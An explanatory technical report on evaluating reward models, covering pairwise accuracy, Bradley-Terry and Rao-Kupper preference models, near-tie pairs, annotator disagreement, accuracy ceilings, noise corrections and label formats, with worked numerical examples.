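# Near-Tie Comparisons and Preference Margin in Reward Model Evaluation

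## Reward model accuracy, preference margins and near-ties

A reward model takes a prompt and a response, usually text written by a language model, and returns a numerical score meant to reflect human preference or correctness. Developers tend to build reward models from language models. They replace the part that predicts the next word with a small layer that outputs a single number, then train the result on records of which responses people chose over others. A higher score should mean that people would prefer the response more often.

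Developers use these scores mainly to choose among sampled answers and to train language models. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes several answers to the same prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Meta did both when it made its Llama 2 chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), its engineers at first sampled several answers per prompt and fine-tuned the model on the top-scoring one, and added a reinforcement learning algorithm only in later rounds. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also lists data filtering as a use. In each case, a systematic fault in the scores can end up in the language model that people talk to, which is the reason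 to test reward models.

The usual test needs preference pairs. A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, with a label that marks the better one. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, describe the procedure they used for RewardBench, an early benchmark. The reward model scores the chosen and the rejected response separately; if the chosen one gets the higher score, the pair counts as a win. The share of wins is the pairwise accuracy, which *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) gives in the form

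Accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[r(chosen) > r(rejected)]

where N is the number of pairs, r is the score, and the bracketed term equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 when it does not. Random scores give 50%. (RewardBench 2 mostly sets one right answer against three wrong ones, which lowers the chance level to 25%, so nobody should compare a percentage from one format with a percentage from the other.)

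The accuracy formula doesn't account for how far apart the two scores are or how confident annotators were in the label. A pair on which every annotator would agree counts as much as a pair that a single annotator labeled with little confidence.

### Why labels on close pairs are nearly coin flips

The usual way of training reward models rests on a formula for paired choices that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

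P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the values of the two responses. The probability depends only on their difference, so adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged. If the two values are equal, the exponential is 1 and the probability is one half. The calculations for three larger gaps follow.

| rA − rB | exp(−(rA − rB)) | P(A preferred to B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.819 | 55.0% |
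| 1 | 0.368 | 73.1% |
| 3 | 0.050 | 95.3% |

At a gap of 0.2, 55 of 100 annotators would pick A and 45 would pick B. If a test set records only one annotator's choice for each such pair, its label will therefore favor the worse response about 45% of the time. Two independent annotators would agree on such a pair 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²), barely above the 50% expected by chance. At a gap of 3, they would agree 91% of the time.

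Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out assumptions about annotators that lead to this formula. Every response has a fixed underlying value. Each annotator perceives that value plus a personal bias, and picks whichever response comes out higher. If the difference between an annotator's two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, the result is the Bradley-Terry formula. A normal distribution gives Thurstone's 1927 model, which also puts close pairs near one half, so the coin-flip result does not depend on the exact curve. The gap between two responses is relative to the spread of the biases. With more careful annotators, whose biases vary less, the same two responses would lie further apart and the labels would be more reliable. The assumption that each response has one fixed value is shakier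 than the assumption about the distribution, because people may want different things from the same answer.

### Three quantities called "margin"

Much of the confusion over the word "margin" arises because r in the formula can mean two things. The formula describes how annotators choose if rA and rB are the underlying values, and it gives a reward model's prediction of those choices if they are the model's scores. Training is meant to make the predictions match how annotators choose. The standard loss, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the response the annotator chose, and it depends only on the difference between the two scores.

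The quality gap is the difference between the underlying values, and nobody observes it directly. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) uses "margin" in this sense, in an experiment that generated preferences from known scores. The experiment compared learning from the original scores with learning from a version that kept the order of the responses but spaced them evenly, so that no two were very close together. The evenly spaced version gave substantially higher accuracy, especially when training data were scarce, and the advantage was largest on the pairs with the smallest margins. Close pairs are therefore difficult for the learner as well as for the person who labels the test.

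The stated margin is how much better an annotator says the chosen response is. Meta's annotators had to choose the better response and then rate it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". This is one person's rating on a coarse scale, so it may not match the quality gap between the two responses.

The score gap is the difference between the reward model's scores for the two responses. *Preference learning in shades of gray* calls this the margin and computes it as the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's.

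An invented example shows how much the quality gap, the annotator's rating and the reward model's score gap can differ. A user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. Response A reads "Ten minutes." Response B reads "Ten minutes, then cool it in cold water." Suppose the quality gap is 0.2 in favour of B, so that 55 people in 100 would choose B. The one annotator who labels the pair likes eggs warm, picks A, and ticks "significantly better". The reward model, which tends to score longer answers higher, gives A 0.5 and B 2.7. The formula converts this score gap of 2.2 into a 90% chance that a person picks B. The test records an error, even though the reward model ranked the two responses as a small majority of people would. The accuracy figure does not show the model's actual fault, a length bias that made the gap eleven times too wide.

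Whether a score gap of the wrong size matters depends on how the reward model is used. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly to identify the good one, so any order-preserving transformation of the true values is enough. By that standard, the size of the gap doesn't matter. For RLHF, however, Malik and colleagues want the gap between correct and incorrect answers to exceed the gaps among correct ones, so that training rewards correctness more than it rewards an arbitrary favourite among the correct answers.

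A small gap between a judge's scores can warn that its preference may be unreliable. *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark for rebuilding scientific figures as editable slides, compares an automated judge's scores with human choices. The judge agreed with the human in 72.4% of 2,990 decisive annotations, but in only 46.7% of the 306 where its two scores differed by less than 2 points. With so few cases, 46.7% is indistinguishable from chance. These results do not show whether the judge erred on those pairs or whether humans would also have disagreed with one another.

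### Two kinds of near-tie

A near-tie is a pair of answers that annotators consider almost equal or split over almost evenly. The simplest cause is that the two answers are equal in quality. Malik and colleagues built a set of such cases with prompts like "Name a color of the rainbow", to which "red" and "green" are equally good answers. Near-ties also occur in ordinary use. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two anonymous language models, voters may call a tie. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 11.4% across well-sampled pairs of models, and 21.1% where the two models were almost evenly matched.

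An even split can also come from annotators who hold strong and opposite preferences. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other is 53. Some annotators want the long answer and others the short one, and neither group finds the choice difficult. The researchers studied two datasets with several annotators per pair. They set aside pairs on which everyone answered "tie" or had only a slight preference, and counted those where annotators still disagreed about the winner. These made up 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotators significantly preferred opposite responses in 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. In the samples the researchers read, length was the most common cause of disagreement, present in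 38% and 44% of cases respectively. Mistakes in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%, so some apparent differences in taste may be cases where one annotator missed an error that another caught.

The Bradley-Terry formula cannot distinguish indifferent annotators from those who strongly disagree with each other, because a 50-50 split gives a score gap of zero in both cases. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs the individual annotations, ideally with stated margins. Indifferent annotators would mark ties or "slightly better", while divided annotators would mark opposite responses as "significantly better".

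Reward models do not reliably distinguish pairs that divide annotators from pairs they agree on. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's aggregated labels, which combine the annotators' separate judgements, and measured the gap between its scores for the two responses in held-out pairs. The gap averaged 1.57 where annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 where most of them saw a tie. Where annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, it averaged 1.34, nearly as wide as where they agreed. Someone who looked only at the scores would mistake most of these divisive pairs for ones the annotators agreed on.

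More recent work on MultiPref makes it doubtful that annotators disagree only because responses are close in quality. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts who labelled a pair disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time. On the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. This does not by itself prove that the two groups want different things, because two people can easily agree by chance. If every label were a coin flip with no ties, the groups would choose opposite winners on half of such pairs. Across the whole dataset, the two groups' majority labels diverged about equally often whether the language models behind the responses were closely matched (48.1%) or far apart (51.4%). This is a better clue, since closeness alone would predict less divergence when the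 models were far apart. Still, a strong model and a weak one can produce equally good answers to an easy prompt, so the gap between models is a poor stand-in for the gap between two particular responses.

### What a score of 65% can mean

A reward model's pairwise accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the test pairs have a clear winner. Suppose a model scores 65% on a test set of 100 pairs. If every pair has a clear winner that any careful annotator would pick, a model that gets 35 wrong is weak. But suppose only 30 pairs have a clear winner and the labels on the other 70 are effectively random. A model that ranks all 30 clear pairs correctly will match about half of the other 70 labels by chance, so it will also score about 65%. No model could expect to score higher on that test, because a fresh set of annotators would reverse many of those 70 labels.

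Meta's safety reward model scored 64.5% on Meta's own safety test in 2023, but its accuracy ranged from 94.3% on pairs marked "significantly better" to 55.3% on those marked "negligibly better / unsure". In 2024 Lambert and colleagues wrote that older human-preference test sets had known accuracy ceilings of 60 to 70%, which they attributed to disagreement among annotators. For *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), Frick, Li and colleagues collected 16,038 human-labelled pairs from Chatbot Arena and excluded tie votes when computing accuracy. The best reward model reached 66.6%, and the best panel of language models acting as judges reached 68.6%. The overall scores of these different systems, all below 70%, are consistent with a limit set by the labels but do not prove that one exists.

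That conclusion would have been premature. A year later, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, reported 77.3% on the same human-preference test for their main 8-billion-parameter model and 79.8% for an experimental version. The earlier open reward models in their comparison had scored between 59.2% and 64.2%. The developers measured these results themselves and gathered training pairs from more than 40 public sources, so it is worth checking whether any overlap with the test pairs. If the gains are genuine, a good part of the earlier shortfall was due to the models rather than the labels.

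A low score on close pairs can still reflect a weakness in the reward model. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) paired long research reports that were similar in length and no more than 10 or 30 points apart on a 100-point scale, depending on the source. The best conventional reward model scored 68.1% and several others about 65%. On the same 160 pairs, seven of the eight general language models and specialised judges prompted to compare the reports scored between 75% and 92%, so the reward models evidently missed differences that the labels captured. However, language models originally scored the reports using rubrics, and people then checked the scores, so the judges may share some biases with the labels. With 160 pairs, a score of 65% also has a sampling error of about 7 points either way.

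To find out which situation an accuracy of 65% reflects, an evaluator first estimates the accuracy ceiling, the highest expected accuracy that any model could reach against the given labels. The evaluator then has to collect labels that record how close each pair was, decide how to score ties, and report accuracy separately for clear and close pairs. The evaluator can remove or down-weight pairs that seem too unreliable, but must then check the removed pairs in case one that annotators called close contains a serious mistake.

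## How close pairs limit the accuracy a model can reach

An evaluator can calculate the accuracy ceiling from the reliability of each label. Label reliability, c, is the probability that one annotator gives the label most annotators would give. It is 1 when everyone agrees and 0.5 when opinion splits evenly. When a pair has the minority's label, a reward model's prediction counts as wrong if it matches the majority's preference.

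Let a be the probability that the reward model takes the majority side of a pair. The model can match the recorded label in two ways. Either the model and the annotator both take the majority side, which happens with probability ac, or both take the minority side, with probability (1 − a)(1 − c). The sum is

Expected measured accuracy = ac + (1 − a)(1 − c) = (1 − c) + a(2c − 1)

A model that always took the minority side would still score 1 − c, and each one-point increase in a raises measured accuracy by only 2c − 1 points. A 10-point increase in a therefore raises measured accuracy by 9 points at c = 0.95, by 1 point at c = 0.55, and not at all at c = 0.5.

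A model does best by always choosing the majority side, which means a = 1. Its expected accuracy on a pair is then c, so the accuracy ceiling of a test set is the average of c over its pairs. A true tie under forced choice has c = 0.5, so even the best model gets half of these pairs wrong on average. If a fifth of the pairs are true ties and the labels on all other pairs are perfect, the ceiling is 90%.

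Swapping a and c leaves the formula unchanged, so a single agreement rate cannot show whether the model or the labels are at fault. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran an existing reward model over five open preference datasets. In four of them, it agreed with the recorded preference on only 70 to 80% of pairs. The researchers suggested that some of the recorded choices were arbitrary or concerned nearly identical responses. They may be right, but the formula gives 75% agreement whether the labels are perfect and a = 0.75, the model is perfect and c = 0.75, or both are right about 85% of the time.

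### A worked case with 1,000 pairs

The following numbers are invented. A test set has 1,000 pairs in three groups. Each pair has one label, and the reward model does better on groups with more reliable labels.

| Pairs | c | a | Expected matches with the labels | Expected matches with the true majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 369 (92.3%) | 388 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 213 (71.0%) | 255 |
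| 300 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 153 (51.0%) | 180 |
| 1,000 | 0.785 on average | 0.823 on average | 735 (73.5%) | 823 (82.3%) |

The model agrees with the true majority on 82.3% of pairs, but its measured accuracy is 73.5%. The ceiling on measured accuracy is 78.5%, so the model can gain at most 5 points on this test, even though it scores 26.5 points below 100%.

Those 5 points also give a distorted picture of where the model fails. It takes the minority side on 177 pairs, and 120 of these are in the closest group. Yet the 120 mistakes cost it only 12 expected matches, while the 45 mistakes in the middle group cost it 27. If a developer fixed every mistake in the closest group, measured accuracy would rise by 1.2 points. The standard error of an accuracy near 73.5% on 1,000 pairs is about 1.4 points, so the evaluator would probably not notice. (Deleting the 300 closest pairs would raise the measured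 figure much more, without any change to the model.)

The ceiling is an expected value, so a model can exceed it by chance. A perfect model would score 78.5% on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points over repeated draws of the labels. A score of 80% on this test would therefore not be suspicious, but a score of 85% would be.

The number of close pairs in a test depends partly on where the responses came from. Sun and colleagues calculated the average share of correct labels when both responses are random samples from one language model and their true values follow a normal distribution. Annotators would label 67.5% of pairs correctly when the spread of quality is narrow, and 84.3% when the variance is ten times larger. These averages are accuracy ceilings, so a benchmark that pairs two samples from the same model can have a ceiling below 70% even if its annotators are as careful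 as those of other benchmarks.

The same paper proves that a model which matches noisy labels closely enough must also put most pairs in their true order. But the guarantee applies only when the agreement rate is above 85%, which no model can be expected to reach on a test like the one in the table.

### What majority voting repairs

The obvious remedy is to ask more people. With three independent annotators, the majority label is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which gives

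c³ + 3c²(1 − c) = c²(3 − 2c)

With a majority vote of three annotators, the reliability of the label rises to 0.896 at c = 0.80 but only to 0.575 at c = 0.55. Five annotators would raise these figures to 0.942 and 0.593, and it would take roughly 160 to make the label on the closer pair 90% reliable. Adding annotators does not improve reliability on a true tie.

The gain from adding a second and third annotator is c(1 − c)(2c − 1), which is largest when c is about 0.79. Voting therefore helps most on pairs of middling difficulty. It helps less on clear pairs, where a single annotator is rarely wrong, and on the closest pairs, where each annotator is barely better than chance. In the 1,000-pair case, three labels per pair would raise the ceiling from 78.5% to 83.8% and the same model's measured accuracy from 73.5% to 77.3%. Anyone comparing results on two benchmarks should check how many annotators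 labeled each pair, since the difference here is as large as many of the improvements developers report between models.

*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) shows the same dependence for correlation. It compares a model's estimates of how safe a street looks with the average of several human ratings, and reports that the highest correlation any model could reach was 0.737 with about 7 ratings per image. The reliability it estimates for a single rating, 0.138, implies a maximum of only about 0.37 with one rating per image. The maximum therefore depends on the particular set of labels, and collecting more ratings per image raises it.

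Majority voting also assumes that annotators disagree because some of them made mistakes. When annotators want different things from an answer, as they often do, the vote records the preference of the larger group.

### Why agreement between annotators is not the ceiling

Evaluators seldom know c for each pair. They often know A, the rate at which two annotators agree, but A is not necessarily the limit on a model's accuracy, even though it may seem that a model cannot agree with people more than people agree with each other.

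A model can agree with its annotators more closely than they agree with each other. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated two annotators who labelled items at random, with probabilities that depended on a single feature of the item. They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 of these noisy labels and tested it on 100 more items. Over 100 runs, the annotators' average F1 score against each other was 0.58, and the classifier's average against the annotators was 0.67. F1 combines the share of actual positives found with the share of positive calls that are correct. The paper also cites an earlier review that found 20 real systems that beat the agreement between their annotators.

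A model can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other, because both annotators' choices are noisy and the model's may not be. If each annotator independently picks the majority side of a pair with probability c, two annotators agree with probability c² + (1 − c)². A model that always picks the majority side agrees with either annotator with probability c, which is higher by (1 − c)(2c − 1). At c = 0.80, the two annotators agree 68% of the time, and the model agrees with each of them 80% of the time.

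If annotators are independent and drawn from one population, an agreement rate of A puts the accuracy ceiling between A and (1 + √(2A − 1))/2. *TripScore* (2025), a benchmark for travel plans, gives the square-root expression as an estimate, assuming that every item is equally reliable. The short proof that this expression is an upper bound when reliability varies, and that A is the lower bound, is original to this report.

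Let x = 2c − 1 for each pair, so that x runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous one. The chance that two annotators agree on the pair is c² + (1 − c)², which equals (1 + x²)/2. The average of this chance over the test set is A, so the mean of x² is 2A − 1. The ceiling is the mean of c, or (1 + mean of x)/2, so its highest possible value for a given A depends on how large the mean of x can be when the mean of x² is fixed.

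- *Lower bound.* A number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square, so x² ≤ x on every pair. The mean of x is therefore at least 2A − 1, and the ceiling is at least (1 + 2A − 1)/2 = A.
- *Upper bound.* By Jensen's inequality, the square of a mean cannot exceed the mean of the squares. The mean of x is therefore at most √(2A − 1), and the ceiling is at most (1 + √(2A − 1))/2.

| Agreement between two annotators (A) | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
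|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 72% |
| 65% | 65% | 77% |
| 70% | 70% | 82% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% |

The ceiling equals A only if every pair is either unanimous or an exact coin flip. When A is 65%, that means 30% of pairs are unanimous and 70% are coin flips. The ceiling reaches its upper bound only if every pair has the same reliability, which is c = 0.77 when A is 65%. Real test sets presumably fall between these extremes. In the invented 1,000-pair case, A is 71.8%, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 71.8% to 83.0%, and the true ceiling is 78.5%.

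A third annotator doesn't narrow this range. With only two possible labels, all three annotators agree on a share (3A − 1)/2 of pairs, whatever the mix of clear and close pairs, so this share adds no information beyond A. A fourth annotator does narrow the range. If S is the share of pairs that split three to one, the mean of x⁴ is 1 − 2S, and by Hölder's inequality the mean of x is at least (2A − 1)^1.5 / √(1 − 2S). In the 1,000-pair case, S would be about 35%, and the lower end of the range would rise from 71.8% to 76.1%. An evaluator could collect four labels on a random sample of pairs and one label on each of the rest.

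The more direct method of averaging the share of annotators on the winning side of each pair badly overestimates the ceiling when there are few annotators. Suppose that every pair is a true tie and three people label each. About a quarter of the pairs will split three to nil and the rest two to one, so the average winning share will be about 75%, although the true ceiling for single labels is 50%. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) raises the same problem for emotion labels, where the calculation uses entropy, a measure of how widely the labels on an item are spread. Estimates of entropy from a few annotations are also biased. The agreement rate A does not have this bias. In the example with ties it averages 50%, as it should, although a small sample will still make it imprecise.

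### The claim that older test sets stop at 60 to 70%

In *RewardBench*, the published version of their 2024 paper, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) repeat their claim that accuracy on some test sets has a ceiling of 60 to 70%. They cite an earlier paper for these figures and name Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data and OpenAI's Learning to Summarize as examples of such test sets.

Those figures could be ceilings or agreement rates, and the difference matters a good deal. If two annotators agree on 60 to 70% of pairs, the ceilings could be anywhere from 60% to 82%, depending on the dataset and its mix of pairs. If the ceilings themselves are 60 to 70%, a ceiling of 70% would require two annotators to agree on between 58% and 70% of pairs, and a ceiling of 60% would require agreement on between 52% and 60%, the low end of which is hardly better than chance. The figures seem more likely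 to be agreement rates, since the statement attributes the limit to disagreement between annotators. In that case, 60 to 70% is the lowest the ceiling could be.

The benchmark's own results also support this view, but not conclusively. Its Prior Sets section averages accuracy over four older test sets, including the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data and Learning to Summarize. The best model in the paper's main table scored 75.3% on this section, and several others scored above 74%. But an average above 70% does not show that any particular set has a ceiling above 70%. If the best model had scored only 70% on each of the two sets named above, it would have needed to average 80.6% on the other two, which is possible. The published per-set scores would be a better test. Partly because of noise, Lambert and colleagues gave this section half weight in the overall score in the 2024 version,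 a sensible precaution whichever view is correct.

The bounds can also check the 79.8% that Skywork-Reward-V2 reported on the Chatbot Arena pairs. If the ceiling really is at least 79.8%, two voters who judged the same pairs independently would have to agree on at least 68% of them. Collecting second votes on a few hundred pairs could test this. However, Arena voters write their own prompts, and a prompt may reveal something about the voter's taste, so a model could predict that voter's choice better than it could predict a stranger's. Second votes from strangers would then understate the ceiling.

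### Correcting a score for label noise

If c is known, the formula can run backwards. Solving for a gives

a = (measured accuracy − (1 − c)) / (2c − 1)

*TripScore* applies a three-option version of this method. In its study, 203 travel specialists compared 1,468 pairs of travel plans. Three specialists judged each pair, and each could choose either plan or say that neither was satisfactory. Two specialists judging the same pair agreed 71.7% of the time. From this rate, *TripScore* derives a reliability of 83.9% for the average specialist and corrects the agreement between its automatic scoring and the specialists from 60.3% to 68.9%.

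The correction assumes that all pairs are equally reliable. As a check, the paper predicts how often all three specialists should agree and gets 59.4%, against an observed 59.0%. This match is weak support for the assumption. With two options, the predicted and observed rates would always match, because the unanimity rate would follow from A alone. With three options, they can differ only because of the few pairs on which each specialist chose a different option.

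When reliability varies between pairs, using a single value of c tends to overestimate the model's accuracy. In the 1,000-pair case, an evaluator who estimated one reliability from the agreement rate, as *TripScore* does, would get 0.83 and correct the measured 73.5% to 85.7%. The true figure is 82.3%. Using the exact ceiling, 0.785, as the reliability of every pair gives a worse estimate, 91.3%. The model is most accurate on the pairs with good labels, so noise lowers its measured score less than the average c suggests, and the correction adds back too much. Correcting each group separately, with its own c, recovers 82.3%. However, the estimate for the closest group is fragile because the correction divides by 0.1, so a sampling error of 3 points in that group's measured accuracy becomes an error of 30 points in the estimate of a.

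Grouping is feasible even with modest resources. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a speaker on the telephone has finished a turn, estimates label accuracy separately for clips on which its two recorded judgements agreed (99.3%, covering 62.3% of the test) and clips on which they disagreed (93.5%). The weighted average puts the ceiling at 97.1%, well above the best model's score of 86.1%. The estimate rests on 197 clips that one person listened to, and the paper warns against reading it as a hard limit, but it was good enough to show that the labels were not what limited the model's score.

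In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) make a correction that seems to go in the opposite direction. They argue that accuracy against majority labels overstates how well classifiers perform because it ignores annotators in the minority. To separate slips from opinions, they first estimate how often annotators contradict themselves when they see the same item again. If annotators do this on a share s of repeats, the chance that any one label is a slip is (1 − √(1 − 2s))/2, the same algebra as the upper bound on the ceiling, applied to one person instead of two. They then remove the estimated slips and score the classifier against each annotator's remaining opinion.

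Developers had reported scores of 0.95 on a well-known task of detecting toxic comments. On that scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of toxic above harmless comments. Gordon and colleagues found that even a hypothetical classifier that always gave the majority label would reach only 0.73 when scored against individual annotators' opinions. They estimated that annotators on that task slipped 12.2% of the time on average. If annotators of a preference pair slipped that often and split 55 to 45, removing the slips would change the split to about 57 to 43, so carelessness at that level would explain very little of the closeness.

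The two corrections measure different things. In the 1,000-pair case, the model's choice matches the majority label on 82.3% of pairs and would match a randomly chosen annotator's label 73.5% of the time. The first figure describes the model better if the minority labels are mistakes. If they are sincere preferences, there is no noise to correct, and 73.5% is how often a user will be satisfied with the model's choice.

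### When the model and the annotators share a bias

All of these calculations assume that model errors and label errors are independent within a pair, so the chance that the model takes the minority side does not depend on whether the annotator gives the minority label. Under that assumption, measured accuracy is lower than a by (2a − 1)(1 − c) for a model that is better than chance. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves a related result, that accuracy against pooled human labels can be a lower bound on accuracy against the unobserved correct label.

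A model that has seen the test labels in training violates the assumption, because it can reproduce the noise in them. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) warns more generally that a classifier that outscores a reasonable simulation of a human may have learned the noise in the dataset. The simulation has to estimate the accuracy ceiling rather than the agreement rate between two annotators, since a good model is expected to beat that rate. Only a score well above the ceiling is suspicious.

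A shared bias towards some surface feature, such as length, is harder to spot. It matters when an evaluator treats a group of pairs as equally reliable. Suppose that in the middle group from the worked case, with c = 0.80 and a = 0.85, hurried annotators and the model both lean towards the longer response. On the half of the pairs where the majority prefers the shorter response, c is 0.65 and a is 0.70. On the other half, c is 0.95 and a is 1. The averages haven't changed, but label errors and model errors are now concentrated in the same half of the pairs. Measured accuracy is 75.5%, while the formula predicts 71.0% from the averages. An evaluator who corrected the measured accuracy using c = 0.80 would conclude that the model sides with the majority 92.5% of the time, when the true figure is 85%.

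The estimate is too high when annotators and the model lean the same way, and too low when they lean in opposite directions, such as when annotators favour long answers and the model favours short ones. An evaluator can check for this by splitting each group according to which response is longer and estimating c separately for each part.

That check fails if the bias is strong enough to sway most annotators. The majority then prefers the longer answer even when it is worse, so annotators agree with one another more often and the estimated ceiling rises. A reward model with the same bias will score close to that ceiling. The annotators' agreement can't be used to detect this bias, so detecting it requires labels from people who examined the responses more closely.

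## Collecting labels: forced choices, tie options and confidence ratings

Evaluators calculate agreement rates and accuracy ceilings from annotators' votes, which can only record what the annotation form allows. Suppose an annotator compares two nearly equal responses and leans slightly towards B. The table shows what the dataset would contain under four formats.

| Format | Entry for the near-tie | Missing information |
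|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | "B" | Whether the annotator saw any real difference |
| Forced choice with a stated margin | "B, slightly better" | Whether "slightly" means a small difference or a guess |
| Tie option | "Tie" | Which way the annotator leaned |
| Forced choice with a confidence rating | "B", confidence 1 out of 5 | How much better B is |

A single forced-choice label doesn't show whether a pair was a near-tie or had an obvious winner, so the evaluator needs labels from more annotators to distinguish the two. Tie options and confidence ratings provide some of this information from a single annotator, but they work well only if annotators use them in roughly the same way, and often they don't.

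### Forced choice and stated margins

Developers who leave out the tie option usually worry that annotators will overuse it. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to call one response "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, and stored the answers as 1, 2 or 3 with a sign for the direction. Annotators could not call two responses equally good, but they could choose "neither response is valid" when both were so bad that picking a winner would be pointless. The researchers left out the tie option to discourage annotators from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder for small differences.

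The annotators had already rated each response for helpfulness on a five-point scale. When two responses had the same rating, the annotators' combined preference still favoured one of them in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that direct comparison picks up differences that separate ratings miss.

However, their method of combining votes can produce a winner from pure guesses. Three to five people judged each pair. The researchers kept the three most similar votes, discarded the pair if those votes were more than 2 points apart, and rounded the average to a whole number. If nobody saw any difference and everyone ticked "slightly better" for a random side, three annotators would produce a winner 25% of the time, when they all picked the same side. Otherwise, their votes would average one third and round to zero. Four annotators would produce a winner 62.5% of the time,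 whenever at least three agreed. Five would always produce one, because at least three must agree. The 45.5% figure could therefore reflect real preferences, guessing, or a mixture of the two.

Under the same rule, three votes that point in different directions but lie within 2 points of each other can only be a mixture of "slightly better" votes for each side, and their combined score is zero. This happened for 22% of pairs in HelpSteer2, although no annotator had called any of them a tie. The researchers left these pairs out of training, along with the 10% whose votes were too far apart.

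A forced choice on a near-tie may also depend on the order of the responses. In HelpSteer2, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. The second response received 56% of the "slightly better" votes but 52% of the stronger ones, so most of the imbalance comes from close pairs. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written the second response more often, or that annotators favoured the response they read last. If order sways annotators, two who see the same order may agree on a near-tie for a reason unrelated to quality. An evaluator should randomise the order for each annotator and record it.

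Stated margins are also hard to compare between groups of annotators. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same scale and combining rule on 40,476 pairs. Combined preferences peaked near "better" in each direction for general, science and coding prompts, but clustered around zero for multilingual prompts. The paper suggests that the two annotation companies may have trained people differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and so led to smaller differences between models.

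Neither explanation is enough by itself. Preferences in the older HelpSteer2 also clustered around zero, even though its annotators came from the same company that labelled HelpSteer3's coding pairs, and both sets of prompts came from the same collection of user conversations. The coding tasks, the later models or a change in the annotators' training might explain the difference. Whatever the cause, an evaluator can't assume that a test set with more "slightly better" labels contains closer pairs.

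### The tie option and the Rao-Kupper model

The Bradley-Terry formula has no place for ties. In 1967 the statisticians Rao and Kupper extended it with a parameter θ (theta), which is at least 1 and controls how readily annotators call a tie. Writing d for the quality gap rA − rB, the probabilities are

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + θ × exp(−d))

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + θ × exp(d))

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) / ((1 + θ × exp(−d)) × (1 + θ × exp(d)))

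Like Bradley-Terry, these formulas follow from logistic errors in annotators' perception. An annotator picks A if the perceived gap is above log θ, picks B if it is below −log θ, and otherwise calls a tie. At θ = 1 the threshold is zero, so ties disappear and the formulas reduce to Bradley-Terry.

If the responses are equally good, d is zero and each one wins with probability 1/(1 + θ). The rest is the probability of a tie:

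1 − 2/(1 + θ) = (θ − 1)/(θ + 1)

At θ = 2, a tie therefore has a probability of one third. The next table gives tie rates for three values of θ.

| Quality gap | θ = 1.2 | θ = 2 | θ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 0.2 | 9.0% | 33.0% | 66.3% |
| 1 | 7.2% | 26.9% | 57.9% |
| 3 | 1.7% | 6.6% | 18.9% |

Annotators with different thresholds will report very different numbers of ties on the same pairs. On equal pairs, an annotator with θ = 5 will call a tie about seven times as often as one with θ = 1.2. The first annotator will call more ties at a gap of 3 than the second does on equal pairs. So a high tie rate can mean close responses, cautious annotators or both.

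Language models used as annotators also differ in how readily they call ties. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, asked two of them whether the responses in each pair were equally good, using the same dialogue dataset of more than 160,000 pairs. Llama 3 marked 847 pairs as ties and Qwen2 marked 3,553. People seem to call ties much more often, although the available human figures come from different pairs. For a given θ, the tie rate is highest when the responses are equal, so an observed tie rate sets a minimum for θ. If all Chatbot Arena voters shared one threshold, the site's 21.1% median tie rate between evenly matched models would require a θ of at least 1.5. Qwen2's rate of about 2% requires a θ of at least 1.05.

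Some benchmark builders discard ties. Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026) built the music benchmark *CMI-RewardBench* from 2,800 comparisons on Music Arena, a site where users compare generated audio clips. They removed failed generations, and they also removed votes of "tie" or "both bad" because users may have different thresholds for treating similar clips as tied. This left 1,340 pairs. Discarding ties avoids mixing these thresholds, but it also removes a large share of the evidence about close pairs.

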